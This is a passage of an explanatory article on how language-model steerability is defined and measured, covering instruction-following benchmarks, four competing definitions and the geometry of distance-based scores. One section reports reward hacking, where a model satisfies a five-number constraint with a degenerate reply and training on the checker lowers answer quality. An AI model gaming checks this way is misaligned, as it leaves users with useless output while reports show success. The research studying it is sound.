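# Steerability of large language models: how it is defined, how it is measured, and what the failures show

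## What steerability is and how language models are tested

Steerability is how reliably a user can get a language model's output to match a goal, across a wide range of goals. Even a very capable model can be hard to steer. The term is used in research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want.

In an example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), a user gives a model the sentence "Cats are animals" and the instruction "Make this harder to read and a little longer." The model's answer begins "Say, felines are totally like..." The new text is longer, and "felines" is a harder word than "cats", but the tone has also become chatty, which the user didn't ask for. Whether the answer counts as a success depends on whether the scoring counts unrequested changes against it.

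### Models, prompts and post-training

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, the program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because this picking, called sampling, is random, the same prompt (the text the user supplies) can produce different answers.

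Models learn the probabilities from huge amounts of text. After this first stage, a model can continue a text plausibly, but it can't yet reliably do what a user asks. The next stage, post-training, is meant to make the model follow instructions and preferences. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes how post-training methods have changed. At first, developers trained models on examples of instructions with good responses, or used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Newer methods use a program to score the outputs. For example, if a prompt asks for a certain word at least three times, the program counts how often the word appears, and the model receives a reward if the count is high enough.

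When people compare model outputs, the results depend on their taste. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the annotators who rank outputs supply the "human preferences" behind alignment, while managers and clients often decide which values come first. The users are more varied, and include students who want help with homework, professionals drafting reports, writers looking for ideas, and people working in a second language.

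Post-training also gives models a default manner. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), they become fluent at being a helpful and harmless assistant but have trouble being anything else. When prompted to talk like a six-year-old or a struggling student, they tend to drift back towards sounding articulate and knowledgeable. The training that makes models follow instructions may therefore also narrow the range of instructions they follow well.

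### What goes into a test

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare models on equal terms. Whoever builds one has to decide which goals to test and how often each should come up, and also how to score an answer against its goal. Chang and colleagues put both decisions into one expression:

$$\text{metric}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z^* \sim P(\cdot)}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(\cdot \mid z^*)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\; \ell(y, z^*)$$

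Here $f$ is the model under test, $z^*$ is a goal, meaning the result a user wants, and $P(\cdot)$ is how often each goal comes up. The prompt $x$ is one of the many ways a user might word that goal, and $P(\cdot \mid z^*)$ is how likely each wording is. The model's answer $y$ is sampled given $x$. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the answer misses the goal (many benchmarks count successes instead, which only reverses the scale). Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, so the formula gives the mean loss over goals, the wordings of each goal, and the model's answers to each wording.

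The loss is averaged over prompts, some of which may be vague. A model asked to make a text "a little longer" may miss the goal because the phrase could mean ten per cent or thirty. The loss also rises when a model ignores a clear request, which is a different fault.

The choice of goals can almost entirely determine a benchmark's result. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 requests to change the politeness of a letter, 95 for more politeness and five for less, and a model always succeeds at adding politeness and always fails at removing it. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, the model's average loss is 0.05, which looks close to perfect. If the two directions have equal weight, the average is 0.5. Chang and colleagues suspect that collections of real chats are similarly skewed towards common requests, so they spread their own goals evenly. This makes a rare request count as much as an everyday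 one, and a company that cares mainly about its typical customer might reasonably choose different weights.

Consistent ways of making AI evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute.

### Four ways to score the same rewrite

Scoring rules differ as much as collections of goals do. Chang and colleagues sort the common ones into four kinds.

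| Kind of score | What the evaluator records | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Whether the answer meets the goal | Instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks |
| Ranking | Which of two answers is better | Preference votes, and the post-training that relies on them |
| Single scale | How far the answer is from the goal on one measure | Questionnaires that probe one behaviour |
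| Distance on several scales | How far the answer is from the goal on all measures together | Chang and colleagues' own steerability test |

To see how they differ, suppose the user's text is a sober 100-word passage and the request is again to make it harder to read and a little longer. A modest rewrite has 120 words, more difficult language and the same tone. A bloated rewrite has 400 words, is exactly as difficult as the modest one, and has a chatty tone.

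A right-or-wrong check might test whether the word count and the reading level have gone up. Both rewrites pass. If the evaluator tightens the rule to between 110 and 130 words, the bloated rewrite scores zero, but so does a rewrite of 131 words. Tone doesn't affect the result unless someone has written a rule for it. The main advantage of such checks is that measurements like word count are hard to dispute.

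A ranking doesn't show how good the winner is. A sensible judge would pick the modest rewrite over the bloated one, but would also pick the bloated one over a rewrite of 900 words. Evaluators also often use a second language model as the judge, and *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that such judges favour the longer of two answers. That bias works against a user who wants only a little more text.

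A single scale records the size of a miss, but if the scale is reading level, the two rewrites score the same, because it measures neither the 280 extra words nor the chatter. A broader scale does not solve this, because it combines several qualities into one score. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge prompt that asks for one whole number from 1 to 10 to cover helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and obedience to the constraints. A six could mean the right length in the wrong tone, or the reverse.

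Distance on several scales gives each attribute its own axis and measures the gap between where the user wanted the text to be and where it ended up. This distinguishes the rewrites, because the bloated one lies far from the goal on length and formality. However, someone has to supply a measuring tool for every axis. Chang and colleagues use four, all of which a program can compute by rule: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The method misses any attribute without an axis, so a rewrite that turned the cats into reptiles could hit all four targets. A single distance also combines excess length with unwanted chattiness, so it has to be broken down further before anyone can say what went wrong.

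### Where instruction-following scores stand

Much of the evidence on whether models do as users ask comes from instruction-following benchmarks, and the best known of these score answers right or wrong. IFEval, which appeared in 2023, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify, such as a length limit or a required keyword. It no longer separates the leading models, which score near the top. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) observed in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that even some models with two billion parameters, very small by current standards, scored above 80%. They then wrote 58 new types of constraint and called the result IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models of the day, scored below 50% on it, although the kind of task was the same. The models had overfitted to IFEval, getting good at its 25 types of constraint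 without getting equally good at constraints in general.

IFBench scores have since climbed, though unevenly. The highest on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm, is 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3. But a model's general ability is a poor guide to how it handles an awkward instruction. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis' index of overall ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says this is because developers put most of their post-training effort into coding and tool use, which seldom improves instruction following.

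Models score much lower on harder tests. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF, released in November 2026, out of conversations in which the user adds constraints at different turns and expects the final answer to meet all of them. They kept a task only if a strong model had solved it at least once in eight attempts, so impossible tasks do not explain the low scores. The best of 14 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on only 48.4% of the tasks that a program checks, and the average across models was 25.1%. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each added constraint reduced the pass rate by about two fifths. The share of individual constraints that models met hardly changed, so the difficulty lay in meeting several at once. Some newer models will do better, but this pattern held for weak and strong models alike,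 and only the two Gemini models had noticeably smaller drops.

Models did better on softer requirements, such as keeping to a persona or writing for a given audience, meeting 90.6% of them when each was counted separately. A language model did most of the judging for these requirements. Changing the judge changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average but left the ranking nearly the same, so the scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how well each one performs.

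It also matters whether a constraint applies to one section or to the whole text. Goldstein and colleagues had models draft documents under sectioned constraints ("this section in German") or global ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 with sectioned constraints and 0.71 with global ones, and no model scored above 0.85 on any set of global constraints. A request to make a text "harder to read and a little longer" is a global constraint.

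### Why a high score does not settle the matter

Instruction-following results are relevant to steerability, since a model that cannot keep to a stated word limit is not steerable on length. But a high score is much weaker evidence that a model is steerable than a failure is that it isn't.

The usual checks don't score how well a model does the user's actual task. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the added constraint that the answer include exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and earned full credit on the constraint check. Three judge models rated that reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the constraint. Among the leading models they tested, higher constraint scores tended to go with lower answer quality. Across five set-ups with small models, training on the checker raised constraint scores from 26.98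 to 44.93 out of 100 and lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

The constraints themselves partly explain why a response can follow instructions and still be poor. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, and it is hard to imagine a good recipe that meets this requirement. But users often make milder trade-offs between constraints and quality, and a score that measures only one of the two cannot show how well a model balances them. Goldstein and colleagues therefore include content requirements in the score, so that an empty document that follows the other instructions scores close to zero.

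Program-checked benchmarks also favour instructions with a clear test, such as "Mention the word at least three times". An instruction like "a little longer" calls for a change of a certain size, but a pass/fail score doesn't record how large the change was. Other instructions can't be checked from the output. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually, which no inspection of the final text can confirm.

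Chang and colleagues say, as does the workshop abstract *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, that gains in instruction following may not carry over to steerability. They are right to hedge, because benchmarks of this kind cannot settle the question. They suspect three specific problems. Poor coverage means that tests leave out rare goals, such as making a letter less polite, or that models serve those goals worse. Miscalibration is a change of the wrong size, as when a user wants a slightly longer text and gets pages. A side effect is a change in an attribute that the user did not ask to change, like the chatty tone that appeared in the sentence about cats.

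## Four definitions of steerability

Researchers use "steerability" for at least four different quantities, and the same model can score perfectly on one and zero on another. Whether a change of the wrong size, or a change nobody asked for, counts as poor steerability depends on the definition.

The first definition is the average distance between a user's stated goal and the model's output, as in the test by Chang and colleagues. They assume that every goal is feasible and count both overshooting and falling short as errors.

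### Reaching what the model can already produce

Someone may fail to get the picture they want from an image generator because the generator can't draw it, or because they can't find a prompt that produces it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes and defines steerability as how well people can get outputs that the model is able to produce.

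Their framework starts from a user's reward function $r$, which gives every possible output a number for how well it suits that user. Let $X$ be the set of all possible outputs, $S_m$ the smaller set that model $m$ can produce, and $h(m,r)$ the output that the user ends up with. For any set $A$, write $r^*_A$ for the highest reward that anything in the set would earn. The user's loss is then $r^*_X - r(h(m,r))$, the difference between the best imaginable output and the actual one. Adding and subtracting $r^*_{S_m}$, the reward of the best output the model can produce, splits the loss in two:

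$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{\left(r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}\right)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\left(r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))\right)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Neither gap can be negative, because $S_m$ lies inside $X$ and the user's output lies inside $S_m$. Suppose a user would rate the ideal picture at 100, the best picture the model can make at 90, and the picture they got at 50. The producibility gap is then 10 points and the steerability gap is 40. Only a more capable generator could recover the 10 points, but a better interface might recover some of the 40.

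In practice, nobody knows a user's reward function, and searching all of a model's possible outputs for the best one is infeasible. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by taking the goal from the model. They generate an output $x_g$, show it to a person, and ask them to prompt the same model to get as close to $x_g$ as possible. The reward is $r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$, where $d$ is the distance between two outputs as judged by other people. The highest possible reward is 0, which $x_g$ earns. Since the model produced $x_g$, the best reward within $S_m$ is also 0, so the producibility gap is 0. The steerability gap is $d(x_g, h(m,r))$, the distance between the goal and the output the person got.

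This excludes from the test any goals that users have but the model can't reach, and leaves only goals that the model readily produces from ordinary captions.

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on ten image generators with 277 people and 554 goal images, allowing five attempts at each image. Separate raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and would have been very satisfied with only 10%. Practice helped only modestly. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Image generators also start from a random number, called a seed, which the users didn't know, but letting users choose the seed made no significant difference.

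Poor descriptions explain only part of this, because the model also failed to follow reasonable ones. In 54% of cases, raters thought the user's first prompt was a better description of the goal image than of the image the model made from it.

People's best attempts beat their first ones by 23% on an automatic similarity score. To find out how much of that was skill, the researchers gave GPT-4o a user's first prompt and asked for variations, without showing it the goal image or the image the prompt had produced. When GPT-4o made as many rewrites as the human, the best one achieved 52% of the human's improvement, and with 20 rewrites the best achieved 87%. So at least half of the improvement could have come from having several tries rather than from learning to steer.

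A smaller study applied the method to five language models. Each model rewrote news headlines in a particular style to create goal headlines. Users saw both the original and the goal, and had five attempts to make the model produce the goal. To stop them from dictating the answer, the study banned any word that appeared in the goal but not in the original. Across 118 goal headlines, raters were very satisfied with the result 17% of the time, and the last attempt was closer to the goal than the first only about half the time. The ban makes the task harder than ordinary writing, where a user who knows the exact headline can type it, so the result applies more to people who would recognise the right text but can't spell it out. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

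The researchers then changed the controls instead of the generator. In a further study, 500 people used the same small generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some rewrote prompts as before, while others chose between two suggested variations of the current image. A program trained on simulated users set how different the two suggestions were. On ordinary images, the average gain in similarity from first to last attempt was 0.025 with text and 0.053 with suggestions. On abstract tile patterns, which are hard to put into words, it was 0.029 with text and 0.072 with suggestions. Under this definition, steerability is a property of the model and its controls together, so it can more than double without any change to the model.

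In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply control theory, the engineering of driving a system to a desired state, to a similar problem. They call an output value, such as a certain text length, reachable from an opening prompt if some series of user inputs gets the model to produce it within a set number of turns. A model is controllable over a range of values if it can reach the whole range from every opening prompt. They treat calibration, meaning that the output follows the setting the user chose, as a separate property.

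Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues draw inputs at random. They divide the output range into $N$ bins and work out how many conversations $m$ they need before they can be confident, with probability at least $1-\delta$, of having hit every bin that comes up with probability $p$ or more:

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

For ten bins, 95% confidence and $p = 0.05$, that is 104 conversations. The researchers found that models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks. A later application, *Controllable AI* (2026), found that most of the output range for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was still out of reach after five turns of plain corrections. The paper calls that region provably unreachable, which is too strong, because the guarantee covers only inputs like the ones the testers sampled. An unusual prompt might still reach it. Conversely,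 an output can be reachable in principle although hardly any user manages to reach it, a failure that Vafa and colleagues observed in people.

### Movement away from the default

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measure how far a prompt can move a model from its unsteered behavior. They are interested in pluralism, the idea that an AI system should be able to represent many value systems instead of one average preference. To do this, a model must be able to depart from its default behavior.

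One definition describes a model's behaviour with an evaluation profile, which is the distribution of scores that its answers earn on a fixed set of test prompts. The scores measure persona dimensions such as agreeableness or political liberalism. For each dimension, the researchers show the model statements and ask whether it would say them. One statement for conscientiousness is "I take a haphazard approach to tasks rather than being thorough and careful." Some statements express the trait and others its opposite, so that a general tendency to answer yes does not distort the result. The answers yield a curve between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the model is to side with the trait.

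To steer the model, the researchers add other statements from the same dimension to its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) and tell it to follow them as principles. The number of statements, $k$, is the steering budget.

They compare profiles with the Wasserstein distance. If one distribution is a heap of sand, this is the least work, counted as the amount of sand times how far it travels, that would reshape the heap into the other distribution. When both heaps are narrow spikes, it is just the distance between the spikes. Let $p$ be the unsteered profile on one dimension and $p_k^+$ the profile after $k$ statements in favour of the trait. Let $\hat{p}^+$ and $\hat{p}^-$ be the profiles of a model whose every answer favoured the trait, or opposed it. The index for steering towards the trait is

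$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat{p}^+)}{W(\hat{p}^+, \hat{p}^-)}$$

This index measures how much closer steering brought the model to the target extreme, as a share of the distance between the two extremes. The index for the other direction, $\gamma_k^-$, has the same form. Both run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that steering moved the model away from the target extreme.

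For example, a model's profile might be a spike at 0.7 on agreeableness, where the extremes are 0 and 1. If one agreeable statement moves it to 0.8, its distance from the upper extreme shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, so $\gamma_1^+$ is 0.1. If one disagreeable statement moves it from 0.7 to 0.3, $\gamma_1^-$ is 0.4. If the agreeable statement had instead moved it down to 0.65, $\gamma_1^+$ would have been −0.05.

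The upward index in this example could not have exceeded 0.3, because the model could move up by only 0.3. Miehling and colleagues call that room the steering capacity and describe their index as relative to it, but the formula divides by the full range. An index of 0.1 may therefore come from a model that is hard to steer but has plenty of room, or from one that is easy to steer but has hardly any. Here the model used a third of its room going up and four sevenths going down, so it is harder to steer upward, but the difference is smaller than the indices of 0.1 and 0.4 suggest.

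The researchers tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, all small by current standards, on 32 persona dimensions. Models tended to move more easily away from a trait than towards it. With a single statement, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it, while IBM's Granite 7B moved 0.05 towards and 0.16 away. More statements usually moved a model further, and the more advanced models moved further and levelled off after fewer statements. Phi-3 medium was an exception and sometimes moved less as statements were added. Some models' defaults left them almost no room to move in one direction. Phi-3 mini, for example, started close to one end of the openness scale.

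Yes-or-no answers are a limited measure of behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge, but some free-form replies changed in the same way. Asked whether it often starts arguments, the unsteered Llama 3 8B replied that it was an AI assistant without personal interactions. After a single statement about ignoring other people's needs, it began its answer with "Yeah! I love to stir the pot".

A log-odds scale deals better with defaults near 0% or 100%. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measures movement as the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one choice's probability to the other's. In its worked example, a model favours the young over the old 60% of the time. A push towards the young raises that to 80%, a change of $\ln(0.80/0.20) - \ln(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.98$. A push towards the old raises their share from 40% to 45%,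 a change of only 0.20. On this scale, moving from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as moving from 50% to 67%, so a model with an extreme default doesn't look rigid just because its percentages move little.

### Fit to a community's norms

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) defines steerability as a model's ability to adapt to the norms, perspectives and communication style of a particular community. The communities are Reddit forums, grouped into 30 contrasting pairs across 19 domains. One pair consists of a forum for parents and a forum for people who don't want children, and another pairs keto dieters with vegans.

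For each topic that both forums discuss, GPT-4o was given a sample of comments from each forum, with the forums' names hidden. It wrote multiple-choice questions with four options and marked the option that each forum would choose. The tested model's prompt may include twelve sample questions with the community's answers, the forum's name, or both. The model's score is the share of its choices that match GPT-4o's answer key, over about 5,500 questions.

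Of the 13 models, Llama 3.3 70B did best, matching the key 64.6% of the time when it had both the examples and the name. With neither, it matched 54.9% of the time, so steering added only 9.7 percentage points. Having both was not best for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the name alone (62.0%), and the small Llama 3.2 3B fell from 42.1% with neither to 36.6% with both.

The unsteered score of 54.9% is oddly high. If the two communities' answers always differed, a model with no cue about which community it is answering for could match only about half of them. Some questions almost certainly have the same answer for both communities (GPT-4o was told only to try for questions that divide them), so part of each score comes from shared views.

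Chen and colleagues compare the models with human experts, whose accuracy they give as 81%. That figure appears to be a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures how far GPT-4o's answer key agreed, beyond chance, with the pooled answers of four volunteers who knew Reddit. The volunteers chose between two options, while the models chose among four. If the two answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.815 would mean that the volunteers and the key agreed about 91% of the time. The human check supports the answer key, but it can't show how far the models fall short of people.

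Results for single domains also need caution. On abortion, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.2% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 28.1%, but those percentages are based on only 32 questions. Although the definition includes communication style, picking a lettered answer doesn't show whether a model can write like a member of the forum.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each definition, through the test that its proposers built, to four awkward cases.

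| Case | Chang and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues | Miehling and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has only one possible output | Poor score | Perfect score | Zero | About chance |
| The default already matches the goal | Success | Success | Close to zero | Success |
| The model moves easily, but too far | Error | Error, unless the user corrects it | High score | Mostly invisible |
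| A profile implies the goal and nobody states it | No target until someone supplies one | Allowed in theory, absent from the test | Partly covered | Partly covered |

A model that can produce only one output has no steerability gap, because users always get the best output it can make. Vafa and colleagues accept this consequence, so they want developers to measure producibility alongside steerability. They also created a milder case by limiting an image generator to one random seed. Users found the generator easier to steer, but it became worse at matching images from other generators.

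The same model does badly under the distance measure, though perhaps not as badly as one would expect. If goals are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on one axis, a model whose output stays at 0.5 whatever the request misses by 0.25 on average. That is better than a model whose outputs land at random points, which misses by a third on average. A distance therefore means little without a baseline for comparison.

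When a model's default behavior already matches the goal, the dispute is about whether success without steering counts as steerability. If a model is polite to everyone, a user who asks for a polite letter gets one, but the movement index is close to zero because the model was already polite. The user will reasonably care about the letter, but a developer who wants to know whether the model can be anything other than polite learns nothing from it.

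*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) has a separate label for traits that a model already shows without steering. It covers activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical states while it generates text. The paper calls a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. It calls a trait "steerable" only if the unsteered model scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. Using separate labels is clearer than counting an already polite model as a steering failure.

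The four definitions disagree most when a model moves too far. If a user asks for a slightly less formal memo and gets slang, the distance measure counts it as a miss. In the reproduction task, the user can ask for less in a later attempt, although the image study suggests that such corrections often fail. The movement index scores the slang higher than the memo the user wanted, because it measures progress towards the extreme. Miehling and colleagues list caricature among the effects they haven't studied. Multiple-choice answers usually can't show how far a model has moved.

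*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) increased the strength of steering and used a judge model to classify outputs as understeered, successful or oversteered. Understeering fell throughout and oversteering rose throughout, so the share of successful outputs rose and then fell. A score that measures only how far outputs move could keep rising while that share falls and users get worse results.

### Goals that nobody states

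In the distance measure, the prompt names every attribute the user wants changed. Vafa and colleagues allow for a reward the user can't articulate, but the user still has to write prompts to pursue it. The other two tests come closer to an implied goal, since the model has to infer a trait from sample statements or a community's outlook from sample answers. But the prompt still explicitly instructs the model to follow the principles or to answer as the community would.

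Often a user gives no such instruction. A vegan who asks an assistant to order dinner may expect it to avoid meat because her profile says she is vegan. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on such details. It puts a complete synthetic profile with hundreds of attributes into the system prompt, then gives the model an everyday task that depends on one or more of them without mentioning the relevant trait. Its 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits in four settings: a questionnaire, a conversation, a website and a desktop application. With a vegan profile, the questionnaire offers dishes such as chickpea curry and beef lasagna. In the conversation, the other party suggests having salmon for just one night. On the website and in the application, a program checks what the model ordered.

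Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 20 model set-ups, passing 84.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%, so current models can often act on an unstated goal, but they do so less consistently than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues ran six OpenAI models on 140 matched scenarios in all four settings, and the share of scenarios that a model passed in all four ranged from only 37.9% to 64.3%.

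GPT-6 Astra passed 64.3% of scenarios in all four settings, although it passed between 80.0% and 89.3% in each setting alone. If its failures in the four settings were unrelated, it would have passed about 52% of scenarios in all four, so the failures overlap to some extent. Chance also plays a part, since repeated runs of two other GPT-6 models on the same tasks agreed only 74% to 92% of the time.

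These results bear on the tests of personas and communities, which both rely on questionnaire-style answers, because a model may report a preference correctly and still not act on it. In the desktop application, GPT-6 Astra failed 17 of the 119 scenarios it had passed as a questionnaire. In another task, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 were setting up a new device for someone sceptical of social media. Both used the interface without trouble but chose photo-sharing and public-feed apps.

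Implied goals are also harder to score fairly than explicit requests, because the user hasn't said what would count as a mistake. Huang and colleagues have the model play the person in the profile, so it is reasonable to require that the trait always govern the choice. An assistant working for that person can't be as sure that the trait applies, because the vegan might be ordering for her guests. Miehling and colleagues warn that a system may infer a user's preferences wrongly.

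### What each definition is good for

The reproduction task suits a team choosing between a text box and other controls, since it measures what real people can get out of the same model. The movement index is useful to a developer who suspects that training has fixed a model's persona too firmly, provided the default appears next to the index. Fit to a community's norms suits a researcher who wants a model to stand in for a social group. The unsteered score should come first, so that agreement the model would have shown anyway isn't counted as steering.

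Defining steerability as distance from a stated goal suits tasks like editing, where the user wants a specific change and its size matters. Only this definition of the four can distinguish a change of the wrong size from a change in something the user never mentioned, because it compares the text's starting point, the user's target and the result. But someone has to write every goal as a set of numbers beforehand, so the definition doesn't cover users who only know what they want when they see it.

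## Scoring the distance between a request and its result

Chang and colleagues measure each attribute of a text with a function that returns a number from 0 to 1. Together, these numbers give the text a position in what they call goal-space. Goal-space is a square when there are two attributes and has four dimensions when there are four, but distances and angles work the same way in both.

Every test involves three points: $z_0$ for the source text the user wants to change, $z^*$ for the user's goal, and $\hat{z}$ for the model's output. If the user wants only to make the text harder to read, $z^*$ differs from $z_0$ only on the reading-difficulty axis.

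### From three points to three scores

The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the output:

$$\|z^* - \hat{z}\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (z^*_i - \hat{z}_i)^2}$$

The sum is over the attributes, and a perfect output has an error of 0. Steerability is the average error over many goals, so a lower number means a more steerable model.

To find out what kind of mistake the model made, they split the error in two. Write $r = z^* - z_0$ for the movement the user requested and $m = \hat{z} - z_0$ for the movement the model made. Both start at the source, so the error is the gap between them, $r - m$. Now draw a line from the source through the goal and ask how far along that line the output got. Call this distance $a$ (it is negative if the model moved backwards), and call the distance by which the output lies off the line $b$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

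$$\|z^* - \hat{z}\|^2 = (\|r\| - a)^2 + b^2$$

The first term is the error in the size of the change and the second is the sideways error. Each becomes a score when divided by a length, but the two lengths are different:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\big|\,\|r\| - a\,\big|}{\|r\|} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{b}{\|m\|}$$

Miscalibration is relative to the movement the user asked for. If a model overshoots by 0.1, its miscalibration is 1 when the user wanted a change of 0.1, and 0.17 when the user wanted a change of 0.6. This seems right, since a small error can ruin the result of a small request. Orthogonality is relative to the movement the model made, and Chang and colleagues interpret it as the proportion of that movement at right angles to the request.

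Suppose the first axis is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The source is at (0.3, 0.4) and the goal is at (0.7, 0.4), so the user wants a harder but equally formal text. One model returns a text at (0.8, 0.7). The text has moved 0.5 along the difficulty axis, which is 0.1 too far, and 0.3 along the formality axis. Its error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.316$ and its miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The total movement is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.583$, so the orthogonality is $0.3/0.583 = 0.51$. The table compares this output with two others.

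| Output | What happened | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.7) | Too hard, and too formal | 0.316 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | Not hard enough, and too formal | 0.316 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | The model copied the source | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

### How to read the scores

The first two outputs have the same miscalibration although one overshoots and the other falls short. The formula takes an absolute value, which removes the direction of the error. A miscalibration of 1 can mean that the model did nothing or that it went twice as far as the user wanted. Averages make this worse. A model that always overshoots by a quarter has the same average miscalibration as one that overshoots by a quarter half the time and undershoots by a quarter the other half, but a user can correct for the first model's error by asking for less. Reporting $a/\|r\|$,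 the fraction of the requested change that the model delivered, would keep the direction.

The same two outputs also have the same side effect, an unrequested rise of 0.3 in formality. Yet the one that overshoots gets the better orthogonality score, because its total movement is longer and the 0.3 is a smaller part of it. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual movement, so it depends on the direction of the output's movement but not its length. An output at (0.31, 0.41), which few readers could tell from the source, scores 0.71, the same as the output at (0.6, 0.7).

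Calling the score a proportion is also a little misleading, because lengths at right angles don't add up the way shares of a total do. A score of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, which means the model moved as far to the side as it did along the request, not that 71% of the change was unwanted.

An output that moves in the opposite direction from the request has an angle of 180 degrees, whose sine is 0. If the user in the example had received an easier text at (0.1, 0.4), the orthogonality would have been 0, the best possible score, and the miscalibration would have been 1.5.

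Chang and colleagues describe copying the source text as a trivial way to minimise orthogonality, although strictly speaking the formula then divides zero by zero. They found a small model doing this on 135 of 1,024 prompts. Copying gives a miscalibration of 1 and an error equal to the whole requested change. A low orthogonality score is therefore good only if the model has also moved the text roughly as far as it should.

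Miscalibration and orthogonality can both improve while the output gets further from the goal, because the two scores have different denominators. Moving the output from (0.6, 0.7) to (0.78, 0.8) lowers miscalibration from 0.25 to 0.20 and orthogonality from 0.71 to 0.64, but raises the steering error from 0.316 to 0.408. Chang and colleagues warn that this can happen in their results. When the scores conflict, the steering error is the one that measures how far the text is from what the user requested.

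A less obvious complication arises when a user asks for more than one change. Suppose the user asks the model to raise difficulty and length by 0.3 each, and it raises difficulty by 0.6 and leaves length alone. The model has moved exactly as far along the diagonal as the user wanted, so miscalibration is 0, while orthogonality is 0.71. Most people would describe this as two errors of size, since difficulty rose twice as much as requested and length didn't change. Under the formulas, the result counts as perfect calibration with a severe side effect, even though the model changed nothing that the user hadn't mentioned.

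In the main test, every request involves three of the four attributes. Three independent directions are at right angles to a request in four dimensions, and two of them involve only the attributes the user asked about. A high orthogonality score therefore means that the model got the mix of changes wrong, but not necessarily that it changed something the user didn't request. To establish that, the fourth attribute has to be checked separately.

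The number of attributes also affects what counts as a high score. If a model moved in a random direction, and the edges of goal-space didn't limit its movement, its median orthogonality would be 0.71 with two attributes and about 0.91 with four. So scores from tests with different numbers of attributes aren't directly comparable.

### Building the probe

To apply the measure, Chang and colleagues need a test set of texts and goals, which they call a steerability probe. They introduced the idea in a 2024 workshop paper, and this section describes the version they published in 2026.

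The 8,303 texts, each between 50 and 2,048 words long, come from four existing collections: 2,996 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 2,903 passages from out-of-copyright books, 2,116 Reddit posts in which people recount embarrassing things they have done, and 288 recaps of television episodes.

Each text gets a score on each of four attributes. The raw scores have different units, so the researchers rescale them using the 8,303 texts as a reference. They drop the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of scores, then scale the rest linearly so that the lowest remaining score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Scores below this range count as 0, and scores above it count as 1. The table gives the resulting scales, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

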